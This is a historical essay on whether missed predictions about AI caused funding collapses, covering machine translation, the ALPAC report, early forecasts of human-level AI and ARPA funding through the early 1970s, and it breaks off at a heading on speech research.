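# Missed promises about AI capability and the collapse of AI funding

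## What an AI winter is and how to test whether a broken promise caused one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which researchers try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or driving a car. Research under that name began in the mid-1950s. Ever since, researchers and their sponsors have predicted what machines would soon do, and many of those predictions did not come true on time. Funding for the field has also fallen sharply more than once. It is harder than it looks to tell whether the failed predictions caused those falls, and the question matters again now that the heads of AI companies are promising machines that match people across most intellectual work.

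An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for AI and reduced interest in it. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, includes pessimism in the description too. The phrase was in use by 1984, when a conference panel discussed the danger of an AI winter (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). Writers usually apply it to two periods, one from about 1974 to 1980 and one from the late 1980s into the 1990s. Historians dispute the first. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh denies that it happened. Muehlhauser (2016) compared several histories of the field for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and found one that calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes".

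"Funding and interest" covers several things that can move separately. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the symptoms of a winter: research money dries up, companies stop investing and shut their pilot projects, articles appear on why the technology failed, and researchers replace the term AI in their proposals with one like "decision support". This relabelling can distort measurements, because if a laboratory keeps its grant but drops "AI" from the title, a count of AI grants will show a loss that never took place. Here, a funding collapse means a large and lasting fall in the money going to a field, a programme or an industry. A bad year for share prices or a drop in press coverage doesn't qualify by itself.

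### Why AI has depended on promises

All research depends to some extent on belief in future results. AI depended on it more than most fields, and Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, gives three reasons. A few well-connected laboratories did much of the early work, so the field relied on a few sponsors. The work needed large, expensive computers. And for its first few decades, AI produced almost no technology with clear commercial potential. Haigh suspects this last reason mattered most, because a saleable product would have attracted other backers. Researchers therefore had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close.

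Other young technologies work the same way. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. They argue that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can yet show what it is worth but investment has to continue. A sponsor at that stage has no sales figures and has to rely on demonstrations, the reputation of the people asking for money, and what they promise.

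Promises made under these conditions tend to grow. Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Fortune* magazine in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had become locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration" (reprinted in Muehlhauser). In his account, the shortage of money came before the exaggeration, whereas the usual account of AI winters puts the exaggeration first.

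### The popular story, and why sequence is not enough

In the usual account, researchers promise too much, the machines fall short, and sponsors lose patience and cut funding. Senator gives a version of this account for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. In that version, excitement in the 1980s ran ahead of careful analysis and led to an AI winter. Senator concludes that researchers should be careful about what they claim. Such caution protects a field's funding if missed promises cause the cuts, but if the cuts mostly have other causes, cautious researchers will lose their money along with everyone else.

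Broken promises may well have caused some AI winters, but the fact that funding fell after a promise failed is not enough to show that the failure caused the fall.

People in AI make so many predictions that almost any funding cut will come after a failed one, whatever the reason for the cut. A fair test would also have to include cases where overpromising was not followed by a collapse, which histories of AI winters leave out because they are about the collapses. Haigh points out that forecasters were also too optimistic about computer graphics and databases, and that those fields eventually met and passed the forecasts. Senator says much the same of the internet, which transformed the world after the hype of the late 1990s and some growing pains.

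The timing of funding cuts can also mislead. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises an account of the 1980s winter by the computer scientist James Hendler, who blames three conditions that coincided. First, the US government had reduced its funding for AI in the 1970s, but the effect took five to ten years to arrive because projects already approved ran their course. Second, AI researchers "disowned" the expert systems that were succeeding in industry and turned to topics where they had made less progress. Third, AI hardware became cheap, which upset the existing order among research groups. On this account, some of what looks like punishment for the promises of the early 1980s was the delayed effect of cuts that officials made before those promises. Hendler's dates fit loosely, since ten years from a cut in 1974 only reaches 1984, when government money was still plentiful, but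 a laboratory can still feel a cut years after officials decide on it.

Several causes can also act at once. For the late 1980s, which everyone agrees was a winter, Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, lists disappointing projects, general budget cuts under President Reagan, the cost of maintaining expert systems, and a shortage of people able to maintain them. A historian who already believes that a broken promise caused the winter will find a real one there, but it may explain only part of the lost funding.

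Finally, people remember promises badly. Brown and Michael describe a common tendency to redefine earlier expectations to fit what happened. Garvey warns that insiders and developers wrote most of the histories of AI, usually from an American point of view. Muehlhauser checked the original texts of some famous early predictions and concluded that the early optimism was real, but that later writers commonly exaggerate what particular predictions implied. Such later exaggerations can't have influenced a sponsor who read the original promise.

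### Five questions for each case

Political scientists use a method called process tracing for this kind of problem. As *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it, the investigator takes a single case and looks for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true. Applying the method to AI funding means asking five questions.

1. Did someone make a dated public promise, and did the funder rely on it? A remark in a magazine is weak evidence. The same claim in a grant proposal or a budget request is much better, because it shows that the person paying had read it.
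2. Did the promise fail? It has to fail visibly, meaning that the people who supply the money can see that it failed and agree that it did. If the laboratory and the sponsor are still arguing about what the target was, the answer is unclear.
3. Did the funder cite the failure as a reason for the cut? Private papers from before the decision count for more than public statements after it.
4. How much money did the funder withdraw, and when? The answer needs a figure before and a figure after, and the date of the decision as well as the date when the payments stopped. It also needs a check on whether the money left the field or only moved to another laboratory or another label.
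5. What other causes were at work? Candidates include a general budget squeeze, a change in the law, a cheaper rival product, or an official who wanted the money for something else.

The answers don't all carry the same weight, and Collier's terms help explain why. An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing proves little. Three of the questions are hoop tests: whether there was a promise, whether it failed, and whether the decision to cut came after the sponsor could have known of the failure. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly confirms an explanation, while failing one only weakens it. A memo in which an official proposes a cut and gives the missed target as the reason would be a smoking gun. Collier calls weaker clues, which lean one way without deciding anything, straws in the wind.

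A funder's public statement is usually a straw in the wind. A sponsor who cut because of the failure will probably mention it, but so will a sponsor who cut for some embarrassing reason and needs a respectable one. In an addendum from 2019, Collier recommends newer work that treats such differences as matters of degree, using Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the failure caused the cut ÷ chance of this evidence if something else did)

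Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of sponsors who cut funding because of a failure publicly blame the failure, and that 40 per cent of sponsors who cut for other reasons do too. A public statement blaming the failure then doubles the odds that it was the cause. If the figures for a private memo are 50 and 5 per cent, a memo multiplies the odds by ten, even though half of the sponsors who cut because of a failure never wrote one. Nobody has real figures like these for AI funding. The arithmetic is useful mainly for showing that the strength of a clue depends on how often it would appear even if the failure were not the cause.

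The addendum also points out that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. In an AI winter, a missed target and a budget squeeze can both contribute to the same funding cut. It is then better to ask how much of the cut would have happened even if the machine had worked.

### Kinds of promise and kinds of funder

How easy the five questions are to answer depends on what was promised. Some promises concern human-level intelligence, meaning a machine that can do more or less whatever a human mind can. Others set a specific technical target, such as a stated accuracy on a stated task by a stated year. Others offer a commercial return, either as savings for a buyer or as profits for an owner.

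A promise of human-level intelligence is the hardest kind to prove broken, because people define the goal differently and the deadline is often so far off that the sponsor who heard the promise will have retired by then. A missed technical target can be shown in a single public test. A missed commercial return shows up in the accounts, and it can happen even when the technology works as promised. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, where solving the problem did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

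Muehlhauser found that the great promises of the 1950s and 1960s were about something like human-level intelligence, while those of the early 1980s were mostly about useful, narrow commercial systems. A bold forecast of thinking machines from 1960 is therefore poor evidence about why a company stopped buying expert systems in 1989.

Funders also differ. A state agency spends public money on a yearly budget and answers to politicians. It tends to leave a paper trail, which helps in testing the cause of a cut, but it may also cut funding for political reasons unrelated to the research. A corporate customer buys or builds AI for its own use, and can stop without explaining why, even if no promise was broken. Senator notes that buyers in the 1980s abandoned specialised AI workstations when general-purpose machines became the better buy. A customer could make that switch while believing the old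 machine had performed as its maker said. Investors pay for a share of future profits, and may leave before a deadline arrives because they doubt it will be met or think other investors are about to leave. For investors, the hoop test about timing must therefore be based on when they began to expect the failure.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory tells a fisheries ministry in 1990 that by December 1994 its program will identify fish from sonar as accurately as a trained observer. The ministry repeats the claim in its budget request and pays the laboratory 4 million a year. In June 1994 parliament cuts all the ministry's research grants by 30 per cent from the following January, which reduces the laboratory's grant to 2.8 million. In a trial that December, the program identifies 61 per cent of the fish correctly and the observers identify 90 per cent. In April 1995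 the ministry cuts the grant again, to 1 million, and in its letter to the laboratory it gives the trial as the reason.

The broken promise probably doesn't explain all of the 75 per cent cut that followed it. The promise was a technical target with a date, the state agency funding the laboratory plainly relied on it, and nobody disputes the result of the trial. But parliament had decided on 1.2 million of the 3 million cut six months before the trial, and laboratories that had met all their targets lost the same 30 per cent. The failure could explain that part only if word of poor results had already reached parliament, which is unlikely because every laboratory's funding was cut by the same percentage.

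The general squeeze doesn't account for the other 1.8 million, because no other laboratory lost anything in April. The ministry's letter cites the trial, though a public letter is limited evidence. If the files also hold a note from March in which an official proposes the cut because of the trial, we can be fairly confident that the broken promise cost the laboratory 1.8 million, or 60 per cent of what it lost.

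In another version of the example, the note is from September 1994. In it, the minister decides to spend the sonar money on satellites and asks for a strict trial in December to justify the decision. The promise, the result, the letter and the sums of money stay the same. The failure may still have made the cut easier, because a pass might have embarrassed the minister into keeping the grant. But the minister had decided on the cut three months before the program failed the trial.

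## Machine translation, 1954–1966

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose funding after a famous promise. American defence and intelligence agencies supplied most of the money because they wanted to keep up with Soviet science.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. Léon Dostert, Eisenhower's wartime interpreter and the head of Georgetown University's language institute, organised the event with IBM. Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, worked out the translation rules. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* gives the fullest account.

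IBM reported "more than sixty" sentences in its press release, and Garvin later published 49. Hutchins counts 61 after adding those that newspapers and a later government committee recorded and leaving out near-duplicates. The system used six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, some whole words and others only stems or endings.

Each entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code determined which rule the program applied. Under that rule, the program looked for a certain code on a neighbouring entry and, depending on the result, printed the first or second equivalent or swapped two words. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed. The ending *-a* had the code for "take the second equivalent", so *ugla* came out as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal".

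The program had no categories for nouns, verbs or subjects. Garvin put the codes wherever they would produce the right answer. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program printed "appears" in only one sentence, about a man named Vladimir who turns up late for work. Garvin had attached the code for that choice to the name Vladimir, so the program could never print "constitutes" when Vladimir was the subject.

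Dostert and Garvin had chosen the sentences and the vocabulary to fit each other. Most sentences were short statements about chemistry in a few fixed patterns ("TNT is prepared from coal"), and about a dozen covered general subjects. None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins concludes that the system could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that the general sentences worked only because Garvin had written entries for them. When Georgetown later began a full-scale project, its researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and dropped it.

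In the press release Dostert forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence", meaning between January 1957 and January 1959, electronic translation in important fields of several languages might well be "an accomplished fact". He hedged by saying that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and he compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk. But he also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within the same three to five years. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating all languages "within a few years", but a week later it ran a much less enthusiastic editorial.

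### The box in the pen

With 250 entries, Garvin could make sure that a neighbouring word always settled a word's meaning, which it often doesn't in ordinary text. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) is the classic statement of this problem. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel knew the field well, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had hired him in 1951 to survey its prospects.

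In Bar-Hillel's example, a little boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into a language with separate words for the two has to choose. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had supposed that enough surrounding words would always settle such a choice. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds only for intelligent readers, who pick the playpen because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen. The text doesn't state these sizes, so giving the machine more of it doesn't help. A program that relies on nearby words also can't distinguish "the pen was in the inkstand" from "the inkstand was in the pen".

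Bar-Hillel's colleagues first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia and even that wouldn't be enough. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

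Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked better than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those still has three possible meanings, only 81 renderings (3⁴) remain. Settling the last four words requires knowledge of the world, and he expected this to take many times the effort already spent, even though the job looks nearly done.

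Researchers in Cambridge disagreed with Bar-Hillel. Masterman (1959) argued that "reasonably idiomatic" automatic translation was feasible, which is a lower target than the one Bar-Hillel attacked. Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence about the box to eight people without any context, and it puzzled them too. This does little to weaken Bar-Hillel's argument, which was about the sentence within its paragraph. Ambiguous words also caused errors in real output. In 1964 or 1965 an Air Force system translated a Russian article on space biology and listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because one Russian word means both. It also translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

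Bar-Hillel wanted sponsors to accept partly automatic translation, with a human editor correcting the output, rather than give up. He complained that his colleagues had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for something better. As early as February 1959, a month after Dostert's outer deadline, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) told at least one sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable aim.

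### What the ALPAC committee compared

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee to advise the three main sponsors of machine translation research: his own agency, the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Academy published the committee's findings in November 1966 as *Language and Machines*.

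The committee accepted two reasons to fund such research. The work could be good science relevant to the agency's mission, or it could clearly promise early savings, better performance or a way to meet an operational need. The committee decided that most of the money for translation had been spent for the second reason, so it compared machines with human translators much as a buyer would.

The Air Force ran the main machine translation service, which translated about 100,000 Russian words a working day. People then corrected the output, a step called postediting. To compare translation options, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts read 11 million Russian words a year. One option was the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators.

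| Method | Yearly cost | Committee's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house translators | $440,000 | Good |
| Contract translators | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine output, postedited | $400,000 | Fair |
| Machine output, unedited | just over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | $310,000 | Excellent |

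Unedited output was by far the cheapest, but it took longer to read, so the committee charged for the readers' time. Per 1,000 Russian words, the human translation cost $21.60 and the machine's $7.63. An analyst cost $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours for the machine version against 0.08 for the human one. With N readers, the saving from using the machine was:

21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N dollars

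Unedited machine translation saved money only if fewer than 18 people read the document. One agency sent out 175 copies of most translations, so the committee concluded that unedited output would lose money.

This result depends heavily on the reading times. The committee took them from a test in which readers needed twice as long for machine output. It also cited a study by the American Institutes for Research in which they were only 21 per cent slower. With that figure, the break-even point moves to between 65 and 85 readers. That is still below 175, but not every copy sent out is read, and the committee itself worried about translations that nobody reads.

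The Air Force service took 109 days for an average document, mostly because of postediting, production and queues. The freelance service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

The evidence on quality was more mixed. In the American Institutes for Research study, readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension than readers of human translations. Postediting cut the gap to 13 per cent. The committee also had seven editors rank ten translations without knowing their origin. The five from the freelance service did better overall than the five from the Air Force, four of which were postedited machine output, but the difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests. The editors ranked an unedited draft by a human translator last.

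The committee also compared sentences from the 1954 demonstration with recent output and remarked that the older translations read better. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw, because Dostert's 1954 system could translate only sentences of the kind chosen for it, while the newer systems were given an ordinary scientific article.

### Too many translators, and two recommendations

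The National Academy of Sciences committee saw no emergency in translation, and much of its report is about the supply of human translators. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The employment office in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. The committee wrote to 45 information offices that had complained of a lack of translators. Of the 25 that replied, only one blamed a shortage of qualified people. More often the offices had no authorised posts. The committee also noted that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his own field in 200 hours or less. It thought it odd to spend large sums on mechanising a poorly paid trade of fewer than 5,000 people.

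It then recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, "including experiments in translation". The committee wanted sponsors to support this as science, whether or not it helped practical translation. It also recommended spending to improve practical translation through faster human work, ways to measure quality, and machine aids such as glossaries. The Academy's reviewers feared that the report by itself might end support for computational linguistics, so Pierce added a figure for the field of $2.5 to $3 million a year, more than the average of about $2 million a year that the government had been spending. Readers have often missed the advice to fund computational linguistics, and Hutchins's summary of the final recommendations lists only the practical measures.

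### Who cut, and how fast

The committee counted $19.8 million of government spending up to 1965: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million directly from the CIA. Hutchins thinks American research on translation itself received closer to $12 to 13 million, because much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment. He gives no comparable total for the years after 1966, so the size of the fall in funding has to be judged from what happened to the projects.

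Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that sponsors had grown pessimistic and had been reducing funds for four or five years. The committee's figures only partly support this. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, then jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year its translation service became fully operational, and dropped again. Georgetown, which depended on CIA money, received nothing after 1963. But the National Science Foundation's grants, totaled by date, rose from about $1 million in 1962 to $1.5 million in 1964.

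After the report, the decline spread across the field. Winfred Lehmann, in *Machine Translation Resurrected*, recalls that funding was "abruptly cut off" and that the National Science Foundation ignored the subject until 1985. Lehmann's project at the University of Texas nevertheless ran until 1975, and one at Wayne State University lasted until 1972. Existing machines also stayed in use for a while. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, between 16 and 20 scientists regularly read unedited translations and told Nelson's source they were satisfied, mainly because they got them quickly. Troike (1976) called the idea that everyone had abandoned machine translation a "widespread myth".

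The damage to the field's reputation lasted longer. In *Later Years*, Slocum recalls that he knew almost nothing about machine translation when he took over the Texas project in 1979, despite his training in computational linguistics. He attributes his ignorance to ALPAC. In Britain, James Lighthill used the committee's verdict in his review of AI.

### Broken promise or lack of demand

Dostert publicly promised results by a certain date, and funding followed. Hutchins credits the demonstration with winning CIA funds for Georgetown, and says government agencies accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically. This shows that the agencies relied more on a general hope than on Dostert's date.

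The promise also failed visibly. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it had to bring in posteditors. Its project director, Ross Macdonald, still disputed the committee's verdict in 1967 and predicted freely usable machine translation within four to five years, though he admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on the field. The public could use machine translation without an editor from the 2000s, when programs trained on large collections of human translations appeared on the web. Neural networks made it much better from about 2016. Today's language models also correctly interpret the word "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example.

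Georgetown's sponsor more than doubled its support after the university missed the 1959 deadline, from between $100,000 and $200,000 a year in 1956–1959 to about $439,000 in 1960 and $438,000 in 1961. The missed deadline therefore did not itself end the funding. If the grants ended in 1963 because of disappointment, it was probably disappointment with what the system could do by then.

The committee did not mention Dostert's forecast of three to five years in its main report. Its two reasons against further spending on practical machine translation were that the machines were not good enough and would not be soon, and that nobody urgently needed them. It added that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need, so a shortage of translators might have saved the funding even though the machines had failed.

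The failure to produce readable translations without editing still looks like a more important reason than the surplus of translators. If unedited output had been as easy to read as human translation, the committee's formula would have shown a saving of $13.97 on every $21.60, and the surplus would not have been an argument against using machines. The original promise also shaped the verdict, because the committee defined machine translation as translation without human editing. The Air Force's 100,000 words a day did not count because people edited them. They would have counted under Bar-Hillel's more modest standard, but postedited output still cost more than good contract translation.

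All this explains the committee's advice better than it explains the cuts. Lehmann (1978), in *Machine Translation*, says the sponsors asked for the review after $20 million had produced no system that worked without heavy postediting, which suggests they were already disappointed. But he was a grant-holder writing more than a decade later, so a CIA or Air Force memo from 1961 to 1963 giving the reason for the early cuts would be much stronger evidence.

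## Predictions of human-level machines and American military funding, 1957–1976

While machine translation projects were trying to deliver one useful tool, a few other American researchers were predicting machines that could do almost anything a human mind can. They too relied largely on military money. In the 1960s their main sponsor became ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, later renamed DARPA. In the usual account, their predictions failed and ARPA cut their funding in about 1974.

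### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology gave a talk to the Operations Research Society of America, which published it in 1958. His co-author was the mathematician Allen Newell. The two had recently written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of theorems in logic, with the programmer Clifford Shaw. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the main passages of the talk.

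Simon said that computers were starting to use heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but can fail, to solve problems for which nobody had a reliable method. He admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and several could play rudimentary chess. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

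| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A computer will be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s; its importance is open to argument, but nobody doubts that today's systems meet the test |
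| A computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" | No agreed date; in the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for the real thing |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs | Has not come true |

Only the chess prediction had a test that everyone could agree on, and it came true 30 years late. The others depend on how one interprets words like "important" and "considerable". Simon could almost have claimed that the music prediction was true when he made it, since he mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge found the results interesting. Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed the predictions by email, and Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again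 for the same reasons.

Simon's boldest claim in the talk was that the range of problems machines could handle would match the range that human minds had tackled. He expected this "in a visible future" but set no deadline, so nobody could say in 1967, or in any other year, that the prediction had failed.

### Which famous quotations hold up

Muehlhauser thinks later writers exaggerate some forecasts, including Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Simon added that people would keep many jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence.

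This reading is probably too kind to Simon, whose forecast seems to have been about as bold as its reputation. His point about jobs rested on comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and drives a bulldozer twice as fast. If there aren't enough machines for both jobs, it is more efficient to use them for the accounts and leave the bulldozer to the person. People can therefore keep jobs that machines are able to do. Simon separated this economic point from the technical one, beginning one with "economically" and the other with "technologically". Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon expected that in "much less than 25 years" machines could technically replace "any and all human functions in organizations".

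In 1959 I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He expected people to have such a machine design a better one, after which progress would explode. In 1962 he estimated that this explosion would come in 1978 and cost 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his date for a machine far more intelligent than any person was "c. 1994 ± 10", 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

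Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. He was more confident in 1967, the year Simon's deadline expired, when he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997.

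The most quoted prediction may have been made up. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had invented the quotation. Bert Raphael, who had spent time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was describing, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but by another account it could barely get down a straight corridor.

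Minsky later recalled agreeing at the time with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is much better evidence of what he was promising because it was published under his own name.

Researchers as a group were less optimistic than these quotations suggest, at least by 1972. In a survey that year, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years (percentages are rounded). The survey apparently did not measure their confidence, and no earlier survey shows what researchers thought in 1957 or 1967.

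Sponsors also heard more cautious forecasts. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He wanted to use the years until then, which he said might number 10 or 500, to build computers that would work in partnership with people. Two years later he became the first head of ARPA's computing office. John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, was openly sceptical on a panel in 1961. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

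### Grants with nothing to deliver

AI research in the 1950s was small and cheap. Minsky and McCarthy started the MIT project after a spoken agreement that gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), this changed radically when ARPA opened its computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, in 1962. At MIT, ARPA's Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. McCarthy moved to Stanford University and founded a laboratory, and ARPA increased Stanford's allocation in 1965. Carnegie, where Simon and Newell worked, became another main centre.

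ARPA gave this money to people it knew, without holding a formal competition or asking for particular results. Licklider had been on the MIT faculty before he joined ARPA. He funded MIT generously, returned there to run Project MAC, and later went back to ARPA for a second term. Haigh reports a claim that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

Licklider justified the spending on military grounds, arguing that AI was a key to better systems for commanding forces. But the grants set no targets for researchers to miss. When Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion passed unmet in 1967, ARPA had no contract that promised one. The agency didn't exist when Simon gave the talk, and his sponsors then were mainly the Air Force and the Navy.

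ARPA kept funding the main laboratories after the missed deadline, and in 1971 it added a programme on speech that cost $3 million a year. Simon's failed predictions may have hurt the field's funding, but only gradually, by making officials less willing to believe later promises. Letters or memos from ARPA would be needed to show this.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over universities. Congress responded with section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, usually known as the Mansfield Amendment, which took effect on 19 November. It barred the Defense Department from spending money authorised by the act on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

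The strict rule covered only the money for fiscal year 1970, and Congress soon loosened it. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, enacted on 7 October 1970, required only that a project have "a potential relationship" to a military function, and the Secretary of Defense decided whether it had one. The next section called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

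Histories give different dates for the restriction. The National Research Council gives 1969, while Haigh says Congress passed it in 1973 and links it to ARPA's renaming as DARPA. The statutes support 1969. Haigh does not name the act he means, and the renaming was in 1972. The date matters because a strict new law in 1973 would be an obvious explanation for cuts in 1973 and 1974. The actual law was four years old by 1973, and Congress had relaxed it after less than eleven months.

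Congress also kept the overall budget nearly level, authorising $450.2 million of research by the "Defense Agencies", the budget heading that covers ARPA, for fiscal 1970 and $452.8 million for 1971. These figures include far more than AI, but they show no sign of a general cut to the agency's funding in those two years.

The amendment still affected how AI researchers worked. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, had given AI its own formal programme and budget line. He and his successors now had to defend that line to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress by pointing to military uses. Some members of Congress asked why the military was paying for programs that played chess and checkers. The National Research Council concludes that funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but that ARPA asked for more interim reports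 and more tangible results.

### Moravec's account of the cuts

Garvey argues in Technology's Stories that ARPA "sobered up" and began to cut funding because the promised thinking machines had not appeared by the start of the 1970s. An important source for this view is Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who was a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s. He told Daniel Crevier, who published a history of AI in 1993, that researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". They delivered less than they had promised ARPA, but felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Moravec recalled hearing that people at the agency wanted to teach some of these researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

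Moravec's account is a second-hand memory from many years later, and it doesn't identify the official, the contract or the proposal. An ARPA memo that said the same thing would be nearly conclusive evidence. Moravec also claimed that McCarthy founded the Stanford laboratory in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That decade ended just as the cuts began. But Moravec wrote this in 1988 and described it as a goal, which is weaker than a promise to a sponsor.

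The amount of money ARPA withdrew in 1973 and 1974 is also hard to determine. The National Research Council's yearly figures for federal AI spending start in 1984, and Haigh gives none for the 1970s, so the only dollar figure connected with these cuts is Moravec's mention of $2 million contracts. His account and the National Research Council's can both be true if the losses fell outside the three universities. The clearest loss was at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate laboratory that had built Shakey and committed itself heavily to robotics.

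ARPA moved money out of robotics after two critical reviews. The first was James Lighthill's report on AI for the British government's research council, published in 1973. It raised questions in Washington, and the Defense Department set up its own panel, the American Study Group, which included some leading AI researchers and shared some of Lighthill's doubts. The panel's work informed George Heilmeier, a Defense Department research official who later became DARPA's director. The agency then favoured research with a definite military mission. The computer scientist Saul Amarel, however, maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect" the United States.

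Heilmeier's own views may explain much of the change. The Good Science Project describes his directorship as the first prominent period in which the agency interpreted usefulness to the military narrowly. Shakey had led to lasting advances in computer planning and vision, which might have been enough to justify its funding under Licklider. Under the new standard, a robot that had difficulty navigating corridors was hard to defend, whether or not anyone had promised more.

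Moravec's explanation is therefore plausible for robotics but unproven. Patrick Winston of MIT remembered the order differently, with the shortage of money coming first.

### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

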